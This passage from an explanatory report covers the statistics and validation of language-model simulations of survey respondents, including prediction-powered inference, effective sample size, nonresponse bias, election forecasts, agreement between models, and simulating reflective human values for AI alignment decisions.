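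If *f* is the prediction, the first average has the expected value E[*f*], and the second has E[*Y*] − E[*f*]. The estimate is their sum, so its expected value is E[*Y*], the true share, however bad the simulator is. If the simulator had predicted 20 points more for everybody, the first average would rise by 20 points, the second would fall by 20, and the estimate would still be 49%.

The same sum can be written as 46 + (58 − 55), which starts from the human answers and adjusts for chance in who was sampled. The simulator predicts that the 100 people sampled are slightly less keen on hearing an assistant's opinions than users in general, so the method adds 3 points. For this adjustment to help, the simulator has to predict which people are keener than others, but it can be wrong about how keen people are overall.

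If the simulator is poor at this, the adjustment adds noise. Researchers therefore multiply it by a tuning weight, λ:

estimate = average answer + λ × (average prediction for the 900 − average prediction for the 100)

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With *n* people and *M* further profiles, the variance of the estimate is

(σ*Y*² − 2λσ*Yf* + λ²σ*f*²)/*n* + λ²σ*f*²/*M*

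where σ*Y*² is the variance of the answers, σ*f*² is the variance of the predictions, and σ*Yf* is their covariance, which is larger when people with high predictions say yes more often. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = σ*Yf* / [σ*f*²(1 + *n*/*M*)]

Hou and Wang work through a case with 100 people, 900 further profiles, an answer variance of 0.25, and a prediction variance and covariance of 0.09 each. The best weight is 0.9, which gives the estimate a variance of 0.00169, compared with 0.25/100 = 0.0025 for the human answers alone. Without a simulator, the developer would have to ask about 148 people (0.25/0.00169) to reach the same variance, so 148 is the effective sample size. In the example about moral opinions, the estimate would become 48.7%, and its standard error would fall from 5.0 points to 4.1.

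These figures assume a good simulator, with a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and answers. For the digital twins in the "funhouse mirrors" study, the correlation was about 0.2. If we lower the covariance to 0.03 to match, the best weight is 0.3 and the effective sample size is only 104. With a weight of 1, it is 86, so using the simulator would be equivalent to losing 14 of the 100 answers.

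A simple rule gives the most that a simulator can add. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show that with a very large number of profiles and well-scaled predictions, the effective sample size is about

*n*/(1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the simulator explains. An *R*² of 0.10 is worth 11% more people, and an *R*² of 0.40 is worth 67% more. The rule counts new profiles, so asking the simulator again about the same 900 users would not help.

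The method can work with some training leakage, but the simulator must not have learned from the 100 people's answers. If it had memorised them, its predictions for those people would be nearly perfect and the correction would be close to zero. The estimate would then include its errors about the other 900.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a closely related method for researchers who want to run a regression or other analysis on the data. Design-based supervised learning gives each person a corrected value, or pseudo-outcome:

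*Ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the prediction, *R* is 1 if the researcher asked the person and 0 if not, and π is the probability of asking that person. Anyone the researcher didn't ask keeps the predicted value. If the researcher asks one user in ten, each person asked represents ten, so their prediction error counts ten times. If the prediction is 0.6, someone who says yes gets 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6, and someone who says no gets 0.6 − 0.6/0.1 = −5.4. Neither number makes sense as an answer, but across many people the values average out to the true share.

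The guarantee comes from how the sample is drawn. The researcher must know π for each person, and π must be above zero for everyone, but it can vary from person to person. The developer might ask half of the users over 70 and one in fifty of the rest, to learn more about a small group without distorting the total. The prediction *g* can also be better than the language model's guess, because a second model learns from the human answers how to adjust that guess. Egami and colleagues split the people into groups and predict each group's answers with a model trained on the other groups, so that no one's answer influences their own prediction.

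Hullman and colleagues note that, for a simple average from a random sample, the correction is the same as in prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1. It therefore lacks the protection of a tuned weight when predictions are poor. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) combines the two ideas by learning how to adjust the predictions and then tuning their weight. If the adjustment is learned badly, the estimate from a large sample is still about as precise as one based on the human answers alone.

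Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. It had little bias and proper coverage on all of them, and its total errors were similar to those of methods that don't guarantee these properties. It also fixed the coverage problem in their simulation with the 90% accurate labels.

Correction also helps protect readers from findings whose direction depends on the researcher's choice of model or prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label news headlines as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts each, and compared the labels with later share prices. Changing only the model or the prompt could reverse the direction of the estimated relationship, so a researcher could try prompts until one gave the desired result. After correction, all models and prompts give estimates of the same quantity, and the choice mainly affects how precise those estimates are.

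### How many human answers simulation saves

The measured gains are small. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on three US survey questions about daily food intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. The tests used 100 human answers per question, four small or inexpensive language models, and four ways of generating answers.

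Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers generated the answers. Tuned correction reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. Most of this accuracy came from the human answers. The tuned weights on the simulated answers averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain averages of the 100 human answers.

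The simulators increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, for food intake with personas that summarised what people had eaten before. Averaged over the three questions, the gains ranged from 1% to 7%. The gains shrank as the human sample grew from 50 to 200. With a fixed weight of 1, every method lost precision, by 32% to 43% on average, so 100 human answers combined with simulated data were only as informative as 57 to 68 human answers alone.

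A larger study of moral judgement gave a similar result. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. This is partly because people often answer the same question differently on another day, which makes their answers hard to predict by any method.

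Wei and Zhu compared language models with ordinary statistical models, using 46 health outcomes and 37 opinion outcomes from two large US surveys. The extra profiles came from more than three million census records. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating a mean.

| Source of predictions | Health outcomes | Opinion outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
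| Statistical model trained on the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the strongest available and were given only demographic facts. Gains were usually even smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after accounting for age and education. A simulator can predict an outcome well but add almost nothing to an estimate of how two groups differ.

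Language models do better relative to statistical models when a question is new. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers. A statistical model reached only 0.33 with 100 human answers and needed about 1,000 to match GPT-5-mini. Most questions about how an AI system should behave have no earlier surveys to train on, so this advantage matters more to alignment researchers than to health statisticians.

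#### A simulator's worth in respondents

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested newer models and used a different method. They asked each simulator directly for the percentage of a population that would choose each option. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would be equally accurate on average:

*r* = *V*/*G*

where *V* is the variance of one person's answer and *G* is the simulator's average squared error. If a simulator is typically 10 points off on questions that split people evenly, it is worth 0.25/0.01 = 25 people.

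Sixteen simulators were each worth between 6 and 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the best. On 250 questions from polls conducted after all the models were trained, the simulators were worth 7 to 49 people each, but these polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where simulators do best. Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on questions from the General Social Survey but 13 to 79 on the other survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorised some of the published results.

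Bang and colleagues treat the simulator as *r* extra respondents whose answers match its predicted shares. Combining it with *n* human respondents gives an estimate as accurate as a survey of *n* + *r* people, so 100 people and a simulator worth 23 are as good as 123 people. The simulator's weight has to reflect its bias. Hou and Wang give an example in which 100 people's answers have a standard error of 5 points, while a simulator has a standard error of 1 point but a bias of 10. The best estimate gives the simulator about 20% of the weight and is as accurate as a survey of about 125 people. Weighting by standard errors alone would give the simulator 96%, and the typical error would be nearly 10 points, about twice that of the human data alone.

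Pooling adds the equivalent of a fixed number of people to the human sample, whereas prediction-powered inference adds a percentage. If a simulator's forecasts of totals are as informative as a sample of 23 people, and its predictions for individuals have an *R*² of 0.05, pooling adds more when the human sample is smaller than about 440, and prediction-powered inference adds more when it is larger. But pooling leaves some of the simulator's bias in the estimate. It reduces the average error over many questions but doesn't give a valid confidence interval for any single question.

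Adding more simulators barely helps, because they make the same mistakes. Together, the sixteen simulators were as informative as 25 people, but would have been as informative as 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best simulator was more than 5 points off, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

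Real answers to other questions helped much more. On a set of weekly US polls, Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people on its own and 33 when combined with twelve other models. It was worth 38 when its prompt included the real results of three other questions from the same poll, and 50 when it included half the poll. The effect was largest for subgroups. For groups such as young voters, it was worth 27 members of the group on its own and 163 once it knew the overall result. Much of this gain came from simple arithmetic. Adding the simulator's predicted gap between the group and everyone else to the real overall result was already worth 116, because most of the simulator's error was the same for both.

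### Correction or fine-tuning

A developer with 1,000 human answers could use some of them to fine-tune the simulator. The developer can't also use those answers to correct it, because the simulator would look more accurate on them than it really is.

The rule for effective sample size shows how much fine-tuning would have to improve the simulator to be worthwhile. If the simulator starts with an *R*² of 0.05, using all 1,000 human answers for correction gives an effective sample size of about 1,053. Using 200 of them for fine-tuning leaves 800 for correction, so the *R*² has to rise above 0.24 for fine-tuning to help. If the developer uses 500, it has to rise above 0.52, which few simulators come near for individual opinions.

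Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 1,000 answers on the food survey. The estimate was closest to the truth when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Using more answers for fine-tuning sometimes made the estimate more precise, but it also made errors larger and results less predictable. They recommend using most human answers for correction, unless the goal is a simulator that can answer follow-up questions, because then there is no single estimate to correct and the quality of the simulated answers matters more. Answers from earlier surveys are also a sensible source for fine-tuning, since using them leaves the whole new sample available for correction.

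### When the human sample is wrong

Correction moves the estimate towards the people who answered. If they don't represent the target, it moves the estimate to the wrong place.

Suppose half of all users want the assistant to give moral opinions, and the developer invites 1,000 users to answer a survey about it, 500 who want opinions and 500 who don't. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second respond, the survey gets 100 answers in favour and 50 against, or 67% in favour. If the simulator had correctly predicted 50%, correcting it with this survey would add 17 points of error, and the result would still come with a confidence interval.

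Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested a method that corrects for people who don't respond. It needs a complete list of everyone invited, a record of who answered, and the assumption that among people with the same profile, responding is unrelated to the answer. When that assumption held, the estimates had little bias if the researchers had correctly modelled either who responds or how people answer, though in some cases the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. When the assumption failed, the intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

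Researchers usually can't check this assumption, because they don't have the missing answers. Hou and Wang suggest stating how much non-respondents might differ from respondents and reporting the resulting range of estimates. If the developer thinks that non-respondents could differ from respondents with the same profile by up to 20 points, and 85% of those invited did not respond, the share could be off by up to 17 points. A range this wide is a reason to spend money on persuading more people to respond instead of on more simulation.

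### One correction for each estimate

A correction that fixes the total can make the estimate for a group worse. Suppose a simulator is 2 points too low for one group and 14 points too low for another of the same size. Adding the average error of 8 points to everyone makes the total right, but the first group is now 6 points too high, three times its original error. Krsteski and colleagues saw this happen on the food survey, where correcting the total reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. To get both groups right, researchers have to correct each one with answers from enough people in that group.

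Coverage also needs to be checked for each question separately, because some methods guarantee 95% coverage only on average over many questions. Hou and Wang point out that this allows 99% coverage on nine questions in ten and 59% on the rest. The questions with low coverage may well be the unusual or sensitive ones. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best simulator's squared error. Prediction-powered inference provides a guarantee for each question, but the guarantee is only approximate and can be poor when there are very few human answers. Only two of the 27 reports that Hou and Wang reviewed had tested coverage at all.

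### Estimating what users want from an assistant

The developer who asks people whether an assistant should give moral opinions needs about 384 answers to estimate a share near 50% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence. Adding simulated answers for plenty of extra profiles reduces this to about 369 if the simulator's predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.2, and to about 246 if they correlate at 0.6. The developer can estimate the correlation by comparing the first 100 people's answers with the predictions, then decide how many more people to ask.

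Most developers have more than one behaviour to decide on. With 3,000 human answers for 30 behaviours, a developer could ask 100 people about each behaviour, or ask 200 people about half of them and simulate the rest. Bang and colleagues compared similar plans with an average of 50 human answers per question. Asking people every question and combining their answers with Fable 5.2's predictions was as good as asking 81 people per question. Asking twice as many people about half of the questions, and giving Fable 5.2 their answers to help it predict the other half, was as good as asking 72. Their polls were mostly about politics, which is covered extensively in models' training data, so simulation may add less for preferences about AI.

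Answers about one behaviour can also help correct estimates about another. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents a method for this and uses it to audit language models' answers to questions about the 2024 US presidential election. The audit examined whether models changed the substance of an answer when told about the user's demographics or politics. People rated how much some pairs of answers differed, and GPT-5-mini simulated human ratings for the rest.

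For each comparison, the researchers used human ratings from all the other comparisons to learn a curve that predicts human ratings from GPT-5-mini's scores. They then corrected the result with the comparison's own human ratings, so a misleading curve could make the estimate less precise but could not bias it. This narrowed the confidence intervals considerably when human ratings were scarce. They also proved that in large samples the curve helps only if it is nonlinear, because prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight already corrects for scores that are merely too high or too spread out.

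Correcting the share does not change the individual simulated choices, which a developer might still use to train the assistant. If the simulator exaggerates how much users like hearing an assistant's moral opinions, a reward model trained on its choices will learn the exaggeration, even if the developer reports the correct percentage.

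## Testing a simulator beyond the data it was checked on

Statistical correction needs human answers to the question under study, but developers often want to use a simulator for questions that nobody has answered yet. Suppose a developer has compared a simulator with real users on 30 questions about how an assistant should behave, and its estimates were off by 5 percentage points on average. The developer now wants to know how many users would want the assistant to contact their family if it thought they were in danger. The developer can expect a similar error on this question only if the simulator's accuracy extends beyond the original 30.

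### Validating before or after simulating

The developer could accept the simulator's answer because the simulator did well on the earlier questions, which is the validate-then-simulate strategy. Or the developer could treat the answer as a guess and check it by asking people, which is simulate-then-validate.

Researchers who validate first differ in how far they extend their results. In examples collected by Hullman and colleagues, some researchers extend them only from one version of a game to another with more rounds. Centaur's creators describe their model, which was trained on psychology experiments, as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words. The developer's 30 questions could justify forecasting that the simulator is usually about 5 points off on questions like these. But it could still be 25 points off on this question, so the 30 questions don't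 justify reporting the simulated share as a finding about users.

In an experiment, researchers who assign people to groups at random can attribute a difference between the groups to the treatment. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that once predictions replace people's responses, researchers can do this only by assuming that the predictions capture everything about the treatment that affects those responses. The assumption comes from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. If a drug lowers blood pressure but also causes clots, the blood pressure results would be misleading about strokes. Similarly, simulated approval of a medical warning would mislead a developer if the warning also frightened people in ways the model didn't predict.

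Simulate-then-validate requires less of the simulator because people's answers support the final claim. Suppose a developer has 100 ideas for a warning, of which 10 would help users. The simulator selects eight of those 10 and 27 of the 90 that wouldn't help. Testing these 35 ideas on people costs about a third as much as testing all 100, and 23% of them work, compared with 10% of the full set. The developer loses two good ideas and won't find out unless it also tests some of the rejected ideas on people.

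This strategy works less well when the real effects are small, as they often are in social science, because a slight bias in the simulator can produce a false effect or reverse the direction of a real one. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 causal relationships, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. They suggest that laboratories publish the simulator's recommendations alongside what people did, so that others can learn how far to trust its rankings. Even *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, which is more optimistic about simulation, currently recommends it only for pilot and exploratory studies.

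### Tests of whether a simulator extends

Researchers often tune a simulator on some of the people in a dataset and test it on the rest. This shows whether the simulator has fitted quirks of the people it was tuned on, but not whether it works for another question. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give an invented example with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another. If people with $20 give between $6 and $9, a model prompted to pick a random number from 6 to 9 will match any subset of them. But the same prompt gives impossible answers when the sum is $5. A model prompted to be "self-interested but fair" might fit both games. To tell the two prompts apart, researchers need to hold out a whole game as well as some of the people.

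They tried this with the game in which players ask for 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. They gave GPT-4o prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and found the mixture of prompts that best fitted fewer than 200 human choices. Other prompts, based on historical figures or personality types, sometimes fitted one version of the game but failed on others. On four new games with different ranges of numbers, the mixture of strategic reasoning prompts had 53% to 73% less prediction error than GPT-4o without special prompts.

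Held-out questions are a weak test if they closely resemble the ones already used. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 poll questions that pollsters repeated within five weeks. The earlier result predicted the later one as well as a sample of 286 people would. Simulators that had not seen the earlier result did as well as samples of 18 to 86 people. A developer should therefore check whether the simulator beats the most recent human answer to a similar question. If it doesn't, the developer can use that answer instead.

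Testing a simulator on material newer than its training data shows how much of its success came from memory. Bang and colleagues tested simulators on 250 polls conducted after the models were trained. The simulators ranked almost exactly as they had on older surveys (a correlation of 0.98), so memory doesn't explain why some models did better than others. But new material can still be of a familiar kind, such as this month's poll on presidential approval.

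Rewording a question shows whether a simulator responds to its meaning. Researchers used this method to find that models gave nearly the same moral ratings to acts with opposite meanings. A developer can also change the wording but keep the meaning. People's answers often shift with wording too, so the proper comparison is between the simulated shift and the human one. This requires human answers to both versions.

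#### Sampling from a defined family

In all of these tests, the researcher chooses the questions and may pick easy ones. To avoid this, Manning and Horton listed the features of a strategic game, such as the range of numbers and the size of the bonus, and combined them in every possible way to define 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random, had 4,500 people play one game each, and compared the choices with predictions from agents they had built months earlier. In an average game, the agents assigned about 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without special prompts. The agents' predictions were also better than those of two standard theories of how people play.

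Because the games were sampled at random from a family of 883,320, the result and its margin of error apply to the whole family. This would hold even if GPT-4o had memorised some of the games, since those would appear about as often in the sample as in the family. But the result is an average, and three players per game are too few to show whether the agents predicted any particular game well. Manning and Horton have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes tools for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic. They registered their experiments in advance, which limits how much those interests could have influenced the analysis.

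An assistant's developer could do the same with 12 topics, five levels of risk, six kinds of user and four styles of reply, which make 1,440 situations. Asking people about a random 150 of them would show how accurate the simulator is on average over all 1,440. But the simulator could still be inaccurate on topics the developer didn't think to list, and users bring up such topics.

Registering predictions before the outcome exists also protects against researchers adjusting the simulator or the scoring after seeing what people did. It's the strictest of these tests, and researchers can run it in public using elections.

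### Forecasts of the 2026 US midterm elections

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a forecast of 14 competitive Senate races. The researchers created 1,000 personas per state, matched to the 2024 election results and to recent figures on party identification, and used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate how each would vote. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day. The results are from preliminary returns:

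| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its overall lean. The squared typical error is the squared lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so removing the lean from both would leave typical errors of √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the polls. The gap between them would shrink from 1.9 points to 0.9.

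Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic ones do badly. It couldn't influence the election result, and it fixed its forecasts in advance. But it built the simulator itself, and a company selling synthetic polls might have built a better one. Fourteen races is also a small sample, especially since a national swing affects all of them together. The test is still more informative than reconstructing past elections, whose results the model could have learned.

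The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between demographic groups right but made the differences too small. Pew's synthetic respondents had exaggerated such differences, so a developer can't assume that simulators always err in the same direction. Their partisan lean also varies. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated voters in the House elections using personas with biographies, memories of events and, in some cases, news. It estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7, whereas Verasight's simulation leaned towards Republicans compared with the polls.

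#### Why a vote is easier to check than an attitude

Even an excellent election forecast would be weak evidence that a simulator can measure values. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, points out that an election ends in a count of ballots, whereas the share of people who "would vote" for someone today is a much less definite quantity. Forecasters can predict the count from the economy, the president's approval rating and who already holds the seat, without representing anybody's opinion. Recht thinks language models are excellent at prediction, and mentions new work by Eva Vivalt in which they forecast the results of randomised trials surprisingly well. He thinks the disagreement among researchers is about measurement.

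Researchers can't settle a disagreement about people's attitudes with a later count. If 60% of users say in one survey that they want honest criticism and 45% say so in another with different wording, researchers have to decide which question better captures what users mean by wanting honesty. A developer can check a forecast of behavior, such as how many users will switch off a setting, by later counting how many do. But users may switch it off because they dislike it, because a friend told them to, or by accident, so a correct forecast doesn't show what they value.

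*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* uses this distinction to reconcile the good and bad results for simulated participants. A model can produce the right outcome by recalling similar results, by following the role in its prompt, or because the agents' interaction generates it. A successful prediction doesn't show which of these happened. On this view, simulations can supply hypotheses and forecasts, but they become evidence about people only when researchers state and test the assumptions that connect the simulation to people. This standard seems about right for a developer who wants to know why users behave as they do, but too strict for one who only needs a forecast.

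### Agreement between models

A developer without human answers to check against might ask several models and trust the result if they agree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this by having six models from four families answer 60 questions from international surveys as people from 12 countries. The study checked whether disagreement between the models could identify estimates that were more than 10 points off.

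Disagreement between the models was a fairly poor guide to errors in estimates of the share of people in one country who choose an answer. Given one clearly wrong estimate and one clearly acceptable one, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure was 87%.

The models' shared errors explain this. Suppose all six models estimate that 70% of Germans and 60% of Japanese people support a policy, when the real figures are 55% and 45%. Their estimates are identical but 15 points too high in both countries. The error cancels when the countries are compared, so the estimated 10-point difference is correct. In Zerhoudi's data, the models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. Comparing countries therefore removes about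 38% of the original error variance (0.58 × 0.65). Another 21% is shared by the models but varies between countries, so it stays in the comparison and disagreement between the models can't reveal it.

To test this explanation, Zerhoudi used human answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error on each question. Subtracting that error from the simulated answers for the other five countries reduced the average error from 19.4 points to 12.9, while the models disagreed exactly as much as before. This result is useful for developers who can survey users in only some of their markets, though an error of 12.9 points is still large.

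Disagreement between models can also help people decide which estimates to check first. Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Among comparisons with enough data to tell whether the error was above 10 points, this lowered the share of wrong estimates from 63.7% to 54.8%. About half of the remaining comparisons didn't have enough data to tell, so passing the filter doesn't show that an estimate is right.

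Better models seem to have the same problem. Bang and colleagues found that the squared distance between the answers of their two strongest simulators was 0.011, while the simulators' distances from the real answers were 0.028 and 0.031. The pattern also appears when models label text. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models identified what students had misunderstood in conversations with maths tutors. The models agreed with one another more than two human raters had before discussing their differences. But the models' majority label matched the final human labels no better than the best single model did, with a kappa of 0.57 compared with 0.60.

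### Choosing settings until the data fit

Agreement with human data can also mislead if researchers tried many set-ups and kept the one that agreed. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, created 252 silicon samples of the same 85 people. The samples differed in the model, its settings, the demographic details in the prompt, and whether the model received the questions together or one at a time. A researcher could defend most of these choices.

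The people had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the replies are). At a temperature of 1.5 the correlation was −0.18, and at 0.5 it was 0.00.

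With so many attempts, a close match is almost inevitable. Cummins could calculate a correlation for 232 of the set-ups. If these correlations had been spread evenly over the same range, about four would have been within 0.01 of the human figure of 0.26 by chance. The human figure was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45, so matching it exactly means little.

A researcher can detect a match that is due to chance by choosing the set-up using half of the people and testing it on the other half. When Cummins did this, the chosen set-up gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, compared with 0.165 in the human data. In the second half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357 in the human data.

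Cummins then returned to *Out of One, Many*, the 2023 study that made silicon samples widely known. One of its tests compared how strongly pairs of answers, such as party and church attendance, were associated in real and simulated data. In the original study, the simulated associations had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones. Across the 53 of Cummins's 66 set-ups that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best set-up's correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80 on new people, probably because this test used 500 people instead of 85. But success on one task didn't carry over to another, since the best set-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full background information, had done worse than most in Cummins's first study.

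Cummins recommends that researchers register the intended use, the human benchmark and the measure of success before running a simulation, and report results for all reasonable set-ups instead of one. For example, a developer who reports that 70% of simulated users want caution should also report the range that other sensible prompts gave, say 52% to 81%. The share of real users who want caution can fall outside this range if all the set-ups share a bias, so the range is not a margin of error for that share.

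### Values that nobody has recorded

The tests so far require people who have answered the question or soon will. No such people exist for some of the values that alignment researchers care about, such as the values of future generations and what people alive today would want after much more thought than anyone has time for.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the second kind of value as a goal for AI. Suppose a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B goes against his request but gives him what he would have asked for if he had known. Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity. A powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together, but only where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

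Paul Christiano's *A Formalization of "Indirect Normativity"* (2012) describes such a process more exactly. It starts from a mathematical model of a particular person, identified from detailed recordings of their brain. The definition places this simulated person in a safe virtual environment with practically unlimited time and computing power, where they can study, run experiments and consult others before writing down a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes. The AI's goal is whatever function this process would produce. The AI can make educated guesses about the result without running the process. For example, it could be fairly confident that the person would not choose human extinction.

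#### The case for simulating reflection

People's current preferences contain factual mistakes, and an AI system that made those preferences permanent would make the mistakes permanent too. Some decisions about AI may also be hard to reverse and will affect people who can't yet be asked. A developer who has to choose an assistant's behaviour this year can't wait for humanity to finish reflecting. Using today's preferences means guessing that people would still endorse them after reflection, and a simulation might provide a better guess.

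The main objection to simulating people who have thought for a thousand years is that no sample of them exists to check the result against. The developer therefore cannot correct the result statistically and can only use validate-then-simulate in its most extreme form, extending results from ordinary surveys to these people.

Small errors may also build up. If a simulated person follows 50 steps of argument, and each step has a 95% chance of going as it would for the real person, all 50 will do so only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). This figure may be too low, because reflection might correct some errors, but nobody knows how often that would happen.

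There may be no single right answer. Someone who hears the arguments for animal rights before those for human dignity may end up with different values than someone who hears them in the opposite order. Yudkowsky anticipated this and called unpredictability in the extrapolation "spread". A researcher can look for spread by running the simulation many times with the arguments in different orders. If the runs reach different conclusions, either the simulator is unstable or real people would also disagree, and the researcher can't tell which. If the runs all reach the same conclusion, it may be because the model is biased toward that answer.

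#### Partial checks

A simulator's predictions could be compared with the results of real deliberations, though these are short. In 2019, more than 500 US voters spent a long weekend discussing policy at an event called America in One Room, with balanced briefing materials and access to experts. The organisers surveyed them before and after, along with a control group that did not attend. A simulator could be given the participants' initial views and used to predict who would change their mind, in which direction and by how much. It should at least be more accurate than a prediction that nobody changes. Since the 2019 results are public, a fair test would need a new event, with the predictions registered in advance.

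Pohl and colleagues found that simulated people who read just three comments did not revise their views the way real people did. A simulator that fails at this is unlikely to predict what someone would conclude after a lifetime of thought. Success over a weekend would support only a modest extension, for example to a week. Researchers could test several lengths of time to see how quickly the error grows.

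Another check is to show people the simulated conclusion with the reasoning behind it and ask whether they accept it. If most people reject it, the simulation may be wrong, although Yudkowsky expected that extrapolated wishes might sometimes be hard to explain to the people they came from. Acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model can write a persuasive case for many conclusions. A researcher could also test an equally well-argued case for the opposite conclusion. If people accept both at similar rates, they are probably responding to the quality of the writing.

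Researchers will eventually be able to score predictions about future people, and they can also test the method on the past. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958 and 94% did in 2021. A model trained only on text from before 1958 could try to predict that change. But values change because of wars, laws and migration as well as reflection, so a correct prediction of history might not show what people would conclude by thinking.

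None of these checks would justify letting an AI system act on a simulated verdict about humanity's considered values. They could justify a more limited use, in which simulated reflection produces arguments that people hadn't considered and real groups then discuss them. This is also a form of simulate-then-validate, with the final decision left to those groups.

### Professional standards

In May 2026, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, published its guidance, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The task force rates synthetic responses, or simulated answers, as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It considers them reasonable for testing a questionnaire before it goes to people, riskier for filling in missing answers, and particularly risky for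 replacing respondents altogether. It avoids the term "synthetic sample" because no sampling takes place.

They also argue that simulation saves the most money on groups that are expensive to reach, but probably represents those groups least accurately.

The guidance sets out four criteria. For the question about contacting a user's family, they would work as follows:

- Validity: the answers concern the intended question. Synthetic respondents who discuss whether the assistant is able to make a phone call have missed the point.
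- Performance: the answers match those of real users closely enough, by a standard that the developer set beforehand.
- Sensitivity: a reasonable change of prompt or model does not reverse the conclusion.
- Reliability: the same procedure gives the same conclusion when repeated next month, even if the company behind the model has updated it in the meantime.

Rothschild and colleagues set no minimum accuracy, because the accuracy needed depends on the task. They warn against assuming that success on one task will carry over to another or will last, and against relying only on language models to evaluate language models. They say researchers should always disclose what they used AI for, how many human respondents took part, and how people validated and supervised the work. A poll made entirely of synthetic respondents would therefore have to report that it had no human respondents. Several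 members of the task force work for organisations that survey real people, such as Gallup and Pew, and others work for technology companies. The report gives the members' opinions and is not binding.

Researchers are further from agreeing on how to validate simulated societies. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a 2026 conference position paper, argues that they have no shared method and may use untested simulations in important decisions. It calls for a shift from building more simulations to creating common benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluations. Common benchmarks would make simulators easier to compare, but they would also worsen the problem Cummins describes, because developers can tune their models to the benchmarks and the human answers may end up in training data. A benchmark for new questions would need a regular supply of fresh human answers.

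The evidence a developer needs depends on what the simulated answers are for:

| Use | Evidence it needs | Example for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting questions | A person reviews the output. It doesn't have to match human answers. | Synthetic respondents reveal that "in danger" could mean illness or crime. |
| Screening ideas | The simulator has ranked similar ideas roughly as people did. People test the selected ideas and a few of the rejected ones. | The developer simulates 100 warnings and tests 35 on users, plus five that the simulator rejected. |
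| Estimating | A random sample of the target population answers this question, and the developer corrects the simulation with their answers. For a forecast without new answers, the simulator's average error on a random sample from a defined family of questions. | The developer reports what share of users want their family contacted, with a margin of error and the number of people asked. |
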